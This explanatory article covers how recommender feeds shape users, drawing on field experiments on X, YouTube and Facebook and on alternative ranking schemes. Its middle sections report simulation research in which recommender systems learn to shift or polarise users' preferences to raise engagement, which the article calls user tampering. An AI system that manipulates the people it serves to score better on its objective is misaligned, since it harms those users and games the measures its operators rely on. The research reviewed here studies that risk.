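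Users can also leave a platform, and the court in the Meta case found that people do treat TikTok and YouTube as alternatives to Facebook and Instagram. However, Bloomberg Government's *Meta Wins FTC Antitrust Trial Over Instagram, WhatsApp Deals* quotes the judge's view that the four platforms had "evolved to have nearly identical" features. Someone tired of one company's videos can switch to another's, but will find it harder to avoid recommended videos altogether.

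The possibility of leaving also protects some users more than others. The court found that Meta shows more ads to people it predicts will not reduce their use much in response, and compared this to ordinary practices such as student discounts. The finding was about ads, not how Meta ranks posts, but it shows that a company can treat users differently according to how likely they are to leave.

### Telling steering from helpful selection

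A feed's steering is a problem when it moves a user away from what she would choose with enough time and information, especially if the company benefits. Nobody has time to look through a million posts to find out what she would choose, so researchers need indirect tests.

One way to test whether a feed steers users is to look at cases where the company's interests conflict with theirs. The court pointed out that Meta shows fewer ads on Reels and was losing revenue in the short term by promoting them, so it had little reason to force them on people who didn't want them. This is good evidence against the simplest kind of steering, where a company pushes whatever earns the most today. It is weaker evidence against steering for profit over several years, because people with Reels were also about 5% less likely to stop using Instagram. A sharper test would compare pairs of posts that a user values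 equally but spends different amounts of time on. If the feed consistently put the more time-consuming post first, the company would gain viewing time without any benefit to her.

Researchers can also ask people afterwards to judge what they were given. Milli and colleagues did this and found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had chosen. The British experiment on defaults tried something similar, but it asked people whether they wanted to keep their current setting, which made it easy to leave the setting unchanged. Asking them to choose again with no option preselected would show more clearly whether the default had given them what they wanted.

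To test for hidden influence, a platform could tell a random group of users why it showed them each post, for example because people like them tend to argue with it. If they stopped replying to such posts, the feed's influence would have depended partly on their not knowing why they saw them. A platform could also test whether it respects users' refusals by counting how often a topic returns after a user rejects it, and asking the user whether they wanted it back.

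## How feeds and users change each other

When a topic that a user has rejected comes back, the user may have started watching it again, or the software may have brought it back by itself. It is hard to tell which, because the feed shapes the user's behaviour and that behaviour then trains the feed. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

The feed shows a baking video, and the woman at the bus stop watches it to the end. The software adds this to her history, which changes her embedding and therefore the posts it finds for her next. When the company later retrains its model, her response is one of a huge number of examples that adjust the predictions for everyone. The next time she opens the app, her feed reflects both changes, and she responds to the posts it shows her.

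The software only has data on how a user reacts to posts it has shown her. A crude system might divide the 100 places in her feed between baking and cycling according to how many clicks each got last time. Suppose she likes both equally and clicks on one post in ten of either kind. By chance, her first feed has 60 baking posts and 40 cycling posts. She clicks on six and four, so the next feed has the same split, as does every feed after it. If the system instead uses the square of the clicks, the share of baking rises to 69%, then 84%, then 96%, even though she still likes both equally.

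A system that divided clicks by the number of posts shown would calculate a click rate of 10% for both subjects and correct the mistake. X does something similar by predicting the probability of each action, but the correction only works for subjects that appear often enough to produce data.

The users can change too. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes two ways this can happen. A feed can change what people are interested in, for example because a false story seems more believable to someone who has seen it before. It can also change who stays on the platform. Suppose a model predicts clicks with 80% accuracy for 600 users and 50% accuracy for another 400, which averages 68%. If half of the second group gets fed up and leaves, the average rises to 72.5%, although the model has not become better at predicting anyone's clicks.

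### When changing the user pays

That improvement was an accident, but a further worry is that software could learn to cause such changes, because users who are easier to predict or keep on the feed bring it a higher reward. This is most likely with reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and learns which ones lead to the most reward over time.

Krueger and colleagues used a simple game to study when this happens. In each round, a program either defects or cooperates. Defecting earns half a point more in that round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. A program trained only on its immediate reward should therefore always defect, and with ordinary training it nearly always did. The researchers also trained many programs side by side, regularly replacing the worst fifth with copies of the best. They did not change the reward, but in large populations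 the programs often learned to cooperate. Comparing programs after several rounds had favoured those whose earlier cooperation raised their later rewards.

A feed would do the equivalent of cooperating if it showed someone posts she is less likely to click on today because they will make her more predictable next month. The researchers also built a toy news recommender with simulated readers, who became more interested in a topic each time they saw it. Adding the same kind of selection made the predictions accurate sooner, but also changed the readers' interests more and altered the mix of readers faster. The readers were designed to be changeable, so the finding is only that the training method made the change larger.

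In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues asked how a company might tell, before launching a feed, whether it will change users' tastes. In their simulation, the value of a post to a user is the dot product of two lists of numbers, one for the post and one for her current tastes. Her tastes drift towards whatever she expects the feed to offer. Users with certain tastes behave more predictably, so a system can get more engagement by moving people towards those tastes.

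The researchers then scored each system's recommendations in three ways: by the tastes users had at the time, by the tastes they started with, and by the tastes they would have developed with a random feed.

| System | Current tastes | Starting tastes | Tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises long-run engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
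| Long-run, with a penalty for shifting tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first column corresponds to ordinary engagement figures, and the long-run system looks best there. However, its recommendations had slightly negative value by the standards users started with. The penalty largely fixed this, but it reduced engagement by almost 30% from the long-run system's level. Few companies would consider that reduction slight, as Carroll and colleagues do.

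The penalty also relies on the assumption that tastes are safest near where they started or where a random feed would have taken them. Someone may be glad that a feed got her into cycling, but this method would count her new hobby against the feed. Carroll and colleagues accept that it will penalise some harmless changes, and they treat a large shift as a reason to investigate.

The penalty has to grow quickly as a company puts more weight on engagement. Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, model a feed that pushes on people's opinions while those opinions determine what the feed recommends. With one user, one topic and one of their penalties left out, the problem has a well-behaved solution if:

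penalty on extreme or shifted opinions > (weight on engagement)² / (4 × penalty on strong recommendations)

Doubling the weight on engagement requires four times the penalty on opinions. If the penalty is too small, the model's optimal policy can make opinions more and more extreme. This result is theoretical, and nobody knows what numbers would describe a real platform.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) define user tampering in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. A system exploits user tampering if it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations could not change what people want.

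They tested this with five simulated users and three news sources: left-wing, centrist and right-wing. The strongly left-wing user began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the others. The researchers also built in a rule that seeing articles from the opposing side made users keener on their own side. Over 30 recommendations, the software first identified which side a user was on. It then mostly showed her articles from the other side, which she rarely clicked on. In the second half, when she had become more partisan, it showed her articles from her own side.

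Deliberately polarising a user could bring in more clicks. If the software always shows a left-wing user left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. But if each right-wing article raised her chance of clicking on a left-wing one by a tenth, up to the simulation's limit of 75%, seven right-wing articles would take her to the limit, and the whole sequence would bring in about 18 clicks. In the researchers' own runs, though, a crude strategy that polarised users only by accident got about as many clicks as deliberate polarisation. The software still settled on deliberate polarisation each time they retrained it, so a system may learn to tamper with users even when this brings in few more clicks than the alternatives.

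This result depends mostly on the rule about opposing articles, and the evidence for that rule is mixed. Showing people more posts from the other side increased polarisation in some field experiments and reduced it in others.

### Whether deployed feeds do this

These results all come from simulations or theory, so they show that a system could learn to change users in ways that serve its objective, but not that any deployed feed has done so. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice. Such influence is also hard to prove under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition, because outsiders cannot build the feed that a company would have ended up with if users never changed.

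X's published formula gives some reason to doubt that its feed accounts for effects this far ahead, because the formula adds up predicted reactions to one post and has no term for what the user will want next month. Instagram's prediction of whether the first post will keep someone in the feed covers only the current visit. But Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms such as Facebook have begun to use reinforcement learning, which can account for effects over a longer period.

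A/B tests could also introduce long-term incentives, even when a model is trained only on short-term results. A company that launches whichever version brings people back most often over several weeks is selecting models much as Krueger and colleagues did in their game. If one version does well because it makes people more dependent on the feed, the company may launch it without knowing why it did well. Nobody has tested whether this happens.

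### A sleep reminder that kept people up

An experiment on a real platform shows that a feed can change what it recommends after users respond to something new. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a campaign on a Chinese short-video app with more than 400 million daily users. In spring 2022, twenty-eight celebrities recorded friendly videos, mostly under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and they should go to sleep.

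The app randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. If one of them opened the app between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m., the software added a small bonus to the reminder videos' scores until one appeared in the feed. Each person therefore got at most one boosted video, on an app that recommends about 400 videos a day to the average user.

Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 people from the campaign group with 100,000 from the control group. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for about six weeks. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

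Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. If the campaign affected people only through the reminders, those who saw one because of the campaign must have almost doubled their late-night use that week. This is a very large response to one short clip, and the study needs to be repeated on another platform before anyone relies on the size of the effect.

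The researchers think the software had been showing some people too little celebrity entertainment. Because these people rarely saw it, the software had little evidence that they liked it. The reminders happened to star celebrities, so people's reactions to them provided that evidence, and the software adjusted their feeds.

The app's later recommendations fit this fairly well. Over the next eight weeks, the share of recommended videos about games rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while books fell by 2.4% and cars by 1.8%. These are relative changes, so games went from 3.92% of recommendations to about 4.07%. Subjects that had often appeared alongside celebrity videos before the campaign tended to gain the most. Time spent on live streams, which a different system recommends, did not change. If the celebrities had only made people fonder of the app, time spent on live streams should have risen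 too.

But the researchers could not see the software update, so they inferred it from the feeds. Celebrity entertainment gained only 0.6%, far less than games, which weakens an explanation based on celebrities. People may instead have stayed up later for some other reason, and the app may recommend more games and fewer cars at 2 a.m. because its scores take account of the time of day.

The researchers' explanation is that the software detected a taste people already had, which would not be user tampering. Either way, a company that tests a well-being message for a week and counts how many people saw it could miss the message's effect on the feed, which in this case may have continued for two months after the message stopped.

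### What creators learn from the feed

People who post also respond to what the feed rewards. Misleading thumbnails spread on YouTube when it recommended videos by clicks, and staff at a Polish political party said their posts became mostly negative after Facebook's 2018 change. Ordinary users adapt as well. In the experiment that hid toxic posts from people for six weeks, their own writing became less toxic, though they may have been copying the tone around them rather than trying to attract an audience.

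X's feeds show how strong the incentives can be. Participants in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues could install a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in both their feeds. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in the chronological feed but 11.3% in the algorithmic one, while political activists supplied 21.5% in the chronological feed and 27.3% in the algorithmic one. A newspaper that notices this has reason to post less on X or to sound more like an activist. The data cannot show whether any newspaper did either.

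Creators can also change the audience, which then changes which content does well. Krueger and colleagues give the example of an outlet that publishes inflammatory articles, attracts readers with extreme views and drives moderate readers away. This can count as an improvement in a recommender system, because the remaining readers click more reliably on the outlet's articles.

Experiments on users tend to miss how creators respond to changes in the feed. If a platform changes the feed for 1% of its users, creators still have a strong incentive to write for the other 99%, so the experiment measures the effect of a different feed filled with the same posts. If the platform made the same change for everyone, the posts would probably change too, and the long-run effect could be larger or smaller than the effect measured in the experiment.

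### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The X experiment is the best evidence that a deployed feed can change what its users think. The survey company YouGov recruited the participants in July 2023, when 76% of them used X's default algorithmic feed and 24% had chosen the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues then randomly assigned everyone to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks.

This produced two experiments. The first, on the 1,206 people who had started on the chronological feed, compared those who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second, on the 3,759 people who had started on the algorithmic feed, compared those who switched the algorithm off with those who left it on. The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For political views, a positive number means a move to the right.

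| Outcome | Switching on | Switching off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Investigations of Trump are unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news views combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarisation | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right by 0.04 to 0.21 standard deviations on the combined measure (95% confidence interval). For example, 25.2% of those who switched it on called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who left it off. Switching it off had no effects that were clearly different from zero. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because that test had three times as many people as the test of switching it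 on.

Neither switch changed which party people supported or their affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly they feel towards their own political side and the other. People seem to have changed their minds about particular issues without changing sides. These shifts appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed.

The algorithmic feed was slightly more conservative than the chronological one. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of it, compared with 14.6% of the chronological feed, but liberal posts were still almost twice as common, at 33.0% compared with 32.0%. The feeds differed more in who was talking about politics. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from activists and far fewer from news organisations.

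### Why switching off did not undo it

Gauthier and colleagues' explanation depends on the accounts people follow. After seven weeks, 11.7% of those who had switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account, compared with 8.0% of those who had not. Conservative activists accounted for most of the difference in the political accounts people followed. The researchers then checked what each person's chronological feed would contain, and found 60% more posts from conservative accounts for people who had spent the seven weeks on the algorithmic feed than for those who had stayed on the chronological one.

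The algorithm can therefore still affect what users see after they turn it off. If the woman at the bus stop follows the baker and then switches to the "Following" feed, she will still see the baker. Someone who has used an algorithmic feed for years may follow dozens of accounts it introduced. Turning it off removes the strangers' posts it recommends and its ranking of the rest, but the user still follows those accounts. This may also be why the chronological-feed experiment on Facebook and Instagram found almost no political effects, since its participants had been using ranked feeds for years.

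The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, fell by 7.4 points. People who began following conservative accounts probably don't explain the whole fall. Some people who already followed conservative accounts may have followed more, and others may have been persuaded by posts the algorithm showed them, without following anyone new. The researchers did not randomly assign people to follow accounts, so they cannot say how much each of these contributed.

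The comparison between switching the algorithmic feed on and switching it off has another weakness, because different kinds of people took part in each. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, more educated and more likely to use X for serious news. Adjusting for these differences did not change the results, but people who actively choose a feed may differ in ways the survey missed, and may react differently to the same posts.

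The study has other limits. About 85% of participants said they mostly or always stayed on their assigned feed, but the researchers could check this only for those who installed the extension. Participants who had to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out, though this does not seem to have caused the results. The list of followed accounts covers only the 2,387 people whose accounts the researchers could examine.

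The experiment also can't show why X's algorithm favoured conservative posts. Elon Musk had owned the company for more than six months at the time, but an earlier study found the same lean in 2016, when Twitter introduced its ranked feed. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), thinks the algorithm promotes whatever political content is most engaging, which in this case was conservative. If so, the same design could push people to the left in another country. X has changed its ranking many times since 2023, so the direction of the effect may be different now.

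The result is stronger evidence of influence than the sleep reminder, because people's stated opinions changed as well as their feeds. But the experiment does not show that X gained anything from the change in opinions, or that its software had learned to cause it, so it is still not evidence of user tampering.

### Moving hostile posts up and down

Another experiment on X did change how people felt about the other political side. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, kept the algorithmic feed but moved certain posts within it. The detailed figures below come from an earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024).

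The 1,256 participants were American Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. A browser extension sent their For You feed to a language model, which checked each political post for eight features, such as hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post counted as hostile if it had at least four of these features. Before the experiment changed anything, hostile posts made up about 10.6% of what people saw.

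The extension left feeds unchanged for three days, then altered some people's feeds for a week. One experiment pushed hostile posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. A separate experiment added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which raised the number people saw by 23%. Each experiment had its own control group, whose feeds the extension did not alter.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.5 points colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues say this is about as much as Americans' feelings towards the other party normally change in three years. Both effects are still small on a 100-point scale, and both confidence intervals come close to zero. The interval for the group that saw fewer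 hostile posts runs from 0.15 to 4.06.

Oddly, seeing 23% more hostile posts had as large an effect as seeing 91% fewer. The added posts may have been more noticeable, because the extension chose ones that matched the reader's politics and could place them near the top. But the intervals are so wide that the true effects could be quite different in size.

People also answered short surveys inside the feed. Those shown fewer hostile posts rated their anger about five points lower on a 100-point scale, and those shown more rated it about five points higher. Surveys after the experiment found no clear difference in emotions, so the effect probably passed quickly. Three-quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, so it is less likely that they were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

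Neither change clearly affected how often people visited, how long they stayed or how much they liked and reposted. This is encouraging for a company that wants a calmer feed without losing users, but the experiment could have missed a small loss. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96%. That difference could be due to chance, but it would matter to a platform if it were real.

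### Small effects on YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* that more partisan video recommendations had little effect on viewers' political opinions. To test YouTube's reputation for leading people step by step to more extreme videos, they built a website that looked like YouTube and changed its recommendations in four experiments with nearly 9,000 people.

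The researchers controlled the recommendations completely, which nobody outside Google can do on YouTube itself. But participants watched for an average of only 23 minutes, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. The experiments are good evidence that one sitting with slanted recommendations does not change many minds, but they cannot show the effect of watching slanted videos every evening for a year.

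Hosseinmardi and co-authors studied what people watch rather than what they think. They used automated accounts to work out what real users would have seen if they had only followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, these accounts watched less partisan content than the people they were based on, according to The Brighter Side of News' *YouTube’s algorithm isn’t radicalizing people, study finds*. Co-author Manoel Ribeiro said on X that someone who followed the algorithm at random would probably see less radical content than usual, Brown (2024) reports in *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content*.

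This suggests that people who watch a lot of partisan videos mostly seek them out, by searching, subscribing or following links from elsewhere. But if the baker had been a political commentator, and the woman had first found him through a recommendation, the study would have counted her later visits to his channel as her own choice. It therefore measures what recommendations add to someone's current habits, and cannot rule out that earlier recommendations helped form those habits.

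Other audits of YouTube have produced conflicting results. *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes one that found a filter bubble (a feed that mostly repeats a person's existing views), particularly for right-leaning users. In another, Ledwich and Zaitsev examined about 800 political channels and found that recommendations favoured mainstream and neutral ones.

### Why the results differ

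Many of these results can be true at once, because the experiments changed different things. Piccardi and colleagues pushed hostile posts so far down some people's feeds that they saw very few. Switching between X's two feeds greatly changed the mix of sources, but both feeds still contained plenty of political argument, so it is not surprising that only Piccardi and colleagues' experiment changed feelings towards the other party. Liu and colleagues changed the political slant of videos, and a calm video from one's own side may give viewers little reason to dislike the other. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that changing which political views people see often does little, while targeting hostility has a measurable effect.

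Some outcomes are also easier to change than others. Someone who has voted for the same party for 20 years is unlikely to leave it because of seven weeks on X, but she may have no firm opinion about a new criminal investigation, so a few dozen posts could change her view of it. An experiment could miss a real change in views of the news if it measures only party loyalty, or exaggerate how much people's politics have changed if it measures only views of the news.

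A short experiment can overstate or understate a feed's lasting effect. Anger rises and falls within a day, so a survey shown in the middle of a feed may exaggerate how much of it lasts. Users also follow more accounts over time, and a study that lasts 23 minutes or a week may miss most of the effect of those accounts.

Platforms also differ. People use X for politics more than they use most other social networks, and Piccardi and colleagues accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. Someone who uses YouTube to learn how to fix a tap gives its algorithm fewer chances to change her politics. The timing may also matter, since the hostile-post experiment took place in the months before a presidential election, when political posts were common and feelings were already strong.

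The starting point is the hardest difference to deal with, because most people available for an experiment have already used an algorithmic feed for years. To avoid this, a platform could randomly assign new users one feed or the other when they sign up. It could then record for several years which accounts they follow, what they watch and what they think about the news, and later swap the feeds to see which effects remain. Unless the platform ran the test in whole countries or languages at a time, it would still miss how creators adapt to each feed, because they would keep writing for everyone else.

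## Ranking for something other than engagement

A platform can keep its recommender system and change what the score rewards. The simplest way is to add a term:

score = engagement score + weight × another prediction

A platform can add other predictions to its ranking, such as whether the user will be glad to have seen a post, or whether people who usually disagree would both like it. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) contains much of the public evidence about such changes. In it, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues combine published research, leaked documents and the results of a workshop attended by staff from seven large platforms. They conclude that ranking by predicted engagement brings people back, and that adding other predictions can bring them back more often.

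### Predicting survey answers

In a satisfaction survey, a company asks a small random sample of users about a post they have just seen, then trains a model to predict how everyone else would answer about every other post. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual posts. But the Knight-Georgetown Institute, the research centre that published *Better Feeds*, found that using such surveys to rank posts was far from widespread, so the companies at the workshop may not be typical.

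The two posts from the earlier example show how a survey term can change a feed. Under X's August weights, before any adjustments, the friend's holiday photograph scored 0.116 and the stranger's parking complaint scored 0.305. Suppose a model predicts a 70% chance that the woman would call the photograph worth her time, and a 30% chance that she would say the same of the complaint.

| | Photograph | Complaint |
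|---|---|---|
| Engagement score | 0.116 | 0.305 |
| Predicted satisfaction | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Total if satisfaction has a weight of 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.365 |
| Total if satisfaction has a weight of 0.6 | 0.536 | 0.485 |

The order flips once the weight on satisfaction passes about 0.47. A company can therefore truthfully say it ranks by satisfaction while giving it too little weight to move many posts.

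Real predictions are also less clear-cut than these. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers. If half of all answers are positive and the predictions are well calibrated, the predictions have a standard deviation of only 0.1, so most fall between 0.4 and 0.6. With predictions of 0.55 for the photograph and 0.45 for the complaint, the weight would have to exceed 1.89 to change the order. The company must either rely heavily on a weak prediction or leave most of the ordering to engagement.

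Even so, a survey term can make a measurable difference. On Facebook Reels, Meta asks some viewers to rate how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes an A/B test of the resulting model on more than 10 million users. High ratings rose by 5.4% and low ratings fell by 6.84%, while engagement also rose, by 5.2%. The better ratings are less impressive than they look, because Meta had trained the model to predict answers to the same question. The question also doesn't measure regret, since a man trying to give up gambling could truthfully give a betting video a high rating.

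In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta compared how well answers to three survey questions helped predict whether someone would come back the next day. People's answers about how likely they were to return for similar posts raised the accuracy of the prediction from 78% to 83%. Their answers about whether the video matched their interests or had been worth their time added almost nothing.

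The researchers then built the first question into the ranking of a video feed. A video got a fixed bonus if the model predicted more than a 76% chance of a positive answer. It lost points if the prediction was below 38%, in proportion to how far below 38% it was. Videos in between kept their old scores. Over 14 days, sessions per user rose by 0.03%, reported content fell by 1.36% and "not interested" responses fell by 2.6%.

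These are improvements, but the comparison between questions weakens the hope that companies will profit from respecting users' time. A company that picks its survey questions by how well they predict return visits will drop the one about whether the time was well spent. It will keep the one closest to its own goal, and a user who regrets her evenings on the app could honestly answer that question "very likely". Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish any long-term value to users.

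Small changes in wording matter too. Several workshop participants said that people rarely rate anything below 4 out of 5 and that "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube dealt with this by making most of the answer options superlatives, up to "absolutely outstanding".

### Quality ratings

A post's quality score is the same for every viewer. It can come from paid raters, from a model trained on their judgements, or from a rule of thumb such as how much traffic a website attracts by itself. Platforms add such scores partly because ranking by engagement often favours the wrong posts. As Moehring and colleagues point out, Zuckerberg wrote in 2018 that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules got more engagement, even from people who said afterwards that they disliked them. In 2021 Facebook stopped ranking political posts higher for predicted comments or shares.

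Facebook also tested removing several quality scores for a random group of users. The biggest effects came from removing the scores that pushed down clickbait and "ad farms", sites that exist mainly to show advertising. After a month, the group was more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users, according to evidence collected by Cunningham and colleagues. YouTube made the opposite change by demoting tabloid-style videos, and watch time fell at first but later rose.

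This is probably because people take months to tire of a feed full of clickbait. But that only gives a company a reason to demote things its users get tired of. People may never tire of political falsehoods that flatter them, so demoting those could permanently reduce engagement.

Quality scores can also be wrong in ways that are hard for users to notice. A rule based on a website's traffic will favour established newspapers over a good new one, and a model that detects insults may penalise someone who quotes an insult to complain about it.

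### Stated preferences and declared values

A platform could rank posts by what users say they want, if it had enough answers. Milli and colleagues simulated this with the tweets from their audit. They scored each of a participant's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1, depending on whether the person wanted to see more like it, and kept the top ten. This selection was less hostile than Twitter's, mainly because it left out opponents' tweets and attacks on the reader's own side. The researchers found no clear difference between the two selections in how readers felt about either party.

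The simulation also suggests a remedy. Many tweets tied because there were only three possible scores, and the researchers first broke ties at random. When they instead put the less hostile tweet first, hostility fell sharply without readers seeing more from their own side. The pool was also very small, and engagement ranking had chosen about half the tweets in it. A platform could search millions of posts for civil ones from the other side. Readers might have welcomed such posts if the pool had contained any.

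Users can also declare their values instead of judging posts one at a time. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a system based on the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of basic human values. Users give each value a weight, and software estimates how strongly each post expresses it. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants built feeds that reflected the values they wanted and differed substantially from their engagement-based feeds. Chan and colleagues mention a similar tool by Kolluri and co-authors that offers 78 qualities, including wisdom and usefulness.

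Ranking a feed by the values a user chooses requires little data from the user, but the results depend heavily on how the software interprets those values. Someone who asks for tolerance could get post after post denouncing the intolerant. Stanford HAI reports that Epstein, whose team built a browser extension that re-ranks feeds this way, warns that the extension might do little more than echo users' tastes.

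### Approval across political divides

Bridging-based ranking favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Suppose 60% of liberals and 10% of conservatives approve of one post, while 35% of each group approve of another. If the groups are the same size, both posts have an average approval of 35%. One simple bridging score multiplies the two groups' approval rates:

one-sided post: 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.06

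shared post: 0.35 × 0.35 = 0.1225

The shared post now scores about twice as high. To calculate this score, a platform needs to know or guess each user's politics, which is sensitive information. Sparkable, a small non-profit network, does without this information by favouring posts that get high ratings from users who have disagreed about other things. X uses a related method to choose which Community Notes to show. These are explanations that users add to misleading posts.

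In 2023, the video site Dailymotion began showing viewers videos on subjects they already liked but with a strong or different opinion. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also counts this as bridging, though showing people views they reject is quite different from finding something both sides accept.

A feed that ranks posts by approval from both sides can promote false posts, and it would rank a true claim low if only one side accepted it. Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026) therefore measured agreement and accuracy separately in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. 500 Americans, half liberal and half conservative, voted on 72 short posts about six topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs on those topics before and after reading a feed of three posts.

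In the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, one of the five feeds imitated personalised engagement ranking by showing posts that the reader's own political side had approved of. It produced the most polarised and least accurate beliefs. The bridging feed increased agreement between liberals and conservatives in some cases. Another feed showed posts that the researchers expected to improve the group's judgements, and it led to more accurate beliefs than random or engagement-based ranking.

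Yet people rated the personalised feed as more insightful. A platform that added survey answers about insight to its ranking score could have moved towards the feed that misled people most. This is a serious problem for satisfaction surveys, because readers are far better at judging whether they enjoyed a post than whether it left them with a false belief.

The experiment differs greatly from ordinary scrolling because people saw only three posts and restated their beliefs straight afterwards. Its version of engagement ranking showed people only posts that their own side liked, while real engagement ranking also promotes posts that users argue with. Choosing posts for accuracy is also easier in an experiment than on a live platform, which would have to rank claims before anyone knew the right answer.

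### Five feeds during an election

The largest independent test of alternative feeds took place around the 2024 American election. For *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), Stray, Baker and colleagues chose three ranking methods through a competition and added two of their own. A browser extension applied these to people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds for up to six months. Of the 9,386 participants, 2,729 kept their normal feeds as a control group.

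| Feed | What the extension did | Fall in affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Bridging | Moved up posts and comments showing qualities such as compassion and curiosity | No clear effect |
| Bridging, less toxicity | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | 0.042 SD |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives take a surprising position | No clear effect |
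| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | No clear effect |
| Added news | Inserted posts from 95 credible news sources, up to 15% of the feed | 0.044 SD |

Across the five feeds, affective polarisation fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, about as much as it usually widens in two and a half years. Some of the narrowing came from people feeling less warmly towards their own party, which not everyone would count as progress. The feeds had no clear effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

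The researchers tested ten main outcomes and found clear effects on three. Even if the feeds had no effect, at least one of ten independent outcomes would pass the usual 5% significance test about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95¹⁰). But the polarisation result is probably not a fluke, because all five feeds moved polarisation in the same direction and ranking hostile posts lower had a similar effect in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

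With the alternative rankings, people spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase suggests that X's own ranking was not maximising the time these users spent there, and that making a feed less divisive does not always reduce the time people spend on it. The feed based on diverse approval, however, reduced time on X.

People also reported slightly worse experiences overall, by 0.038 SD, mostly because of the added news and the posts that challenged stereotypes. So people got less enjoyment from one of the two feeds that clearly reduced polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be upsetting, and that the extension may have removed posts people valued to make room.

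The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media mainly on their phones, so the effect might be larger if a platform made the same change everywhere. Creators might also write differently if every feed rewarded compassion, though some would surely learn to express compassion they don't feel.

### Written instructions and outside rankers

Users could also describe the feed they want in a sentence or two, and a language model could score posts against the description. The workshop participants thought this might help people who want something the existing controls don't offer. They doubted that many would do it, because on most platforms at most a few per cent of users use any control other than following. They also worried that it would be hard to give the model enough information about each post. That is less of an obstacle now that X and Meta use language models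 to analyse posts, but users are no more willing to change their settings than before.

Users could also choose a ranker from someone other than the platform. Stray and colleagues' extension worked much like this. It intercepted the first 30 to 50 posts the platform had chosen, sent them to the researchers' server and displayed them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. An outside ranker like this depends heavily on the candidates the platform finds, so it can't move up a good post that the platform never retrieved.

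An outside ranker also sees everything in the user's feed. The researchers collected 196 million items from consenting participants, and a company with the same access could learn a great deal about its customers. Someone also has to pay for the server, and if the money came from advertising, the ranker would have the same reason as the platform to keep people scrolling.

### What a better feed costs

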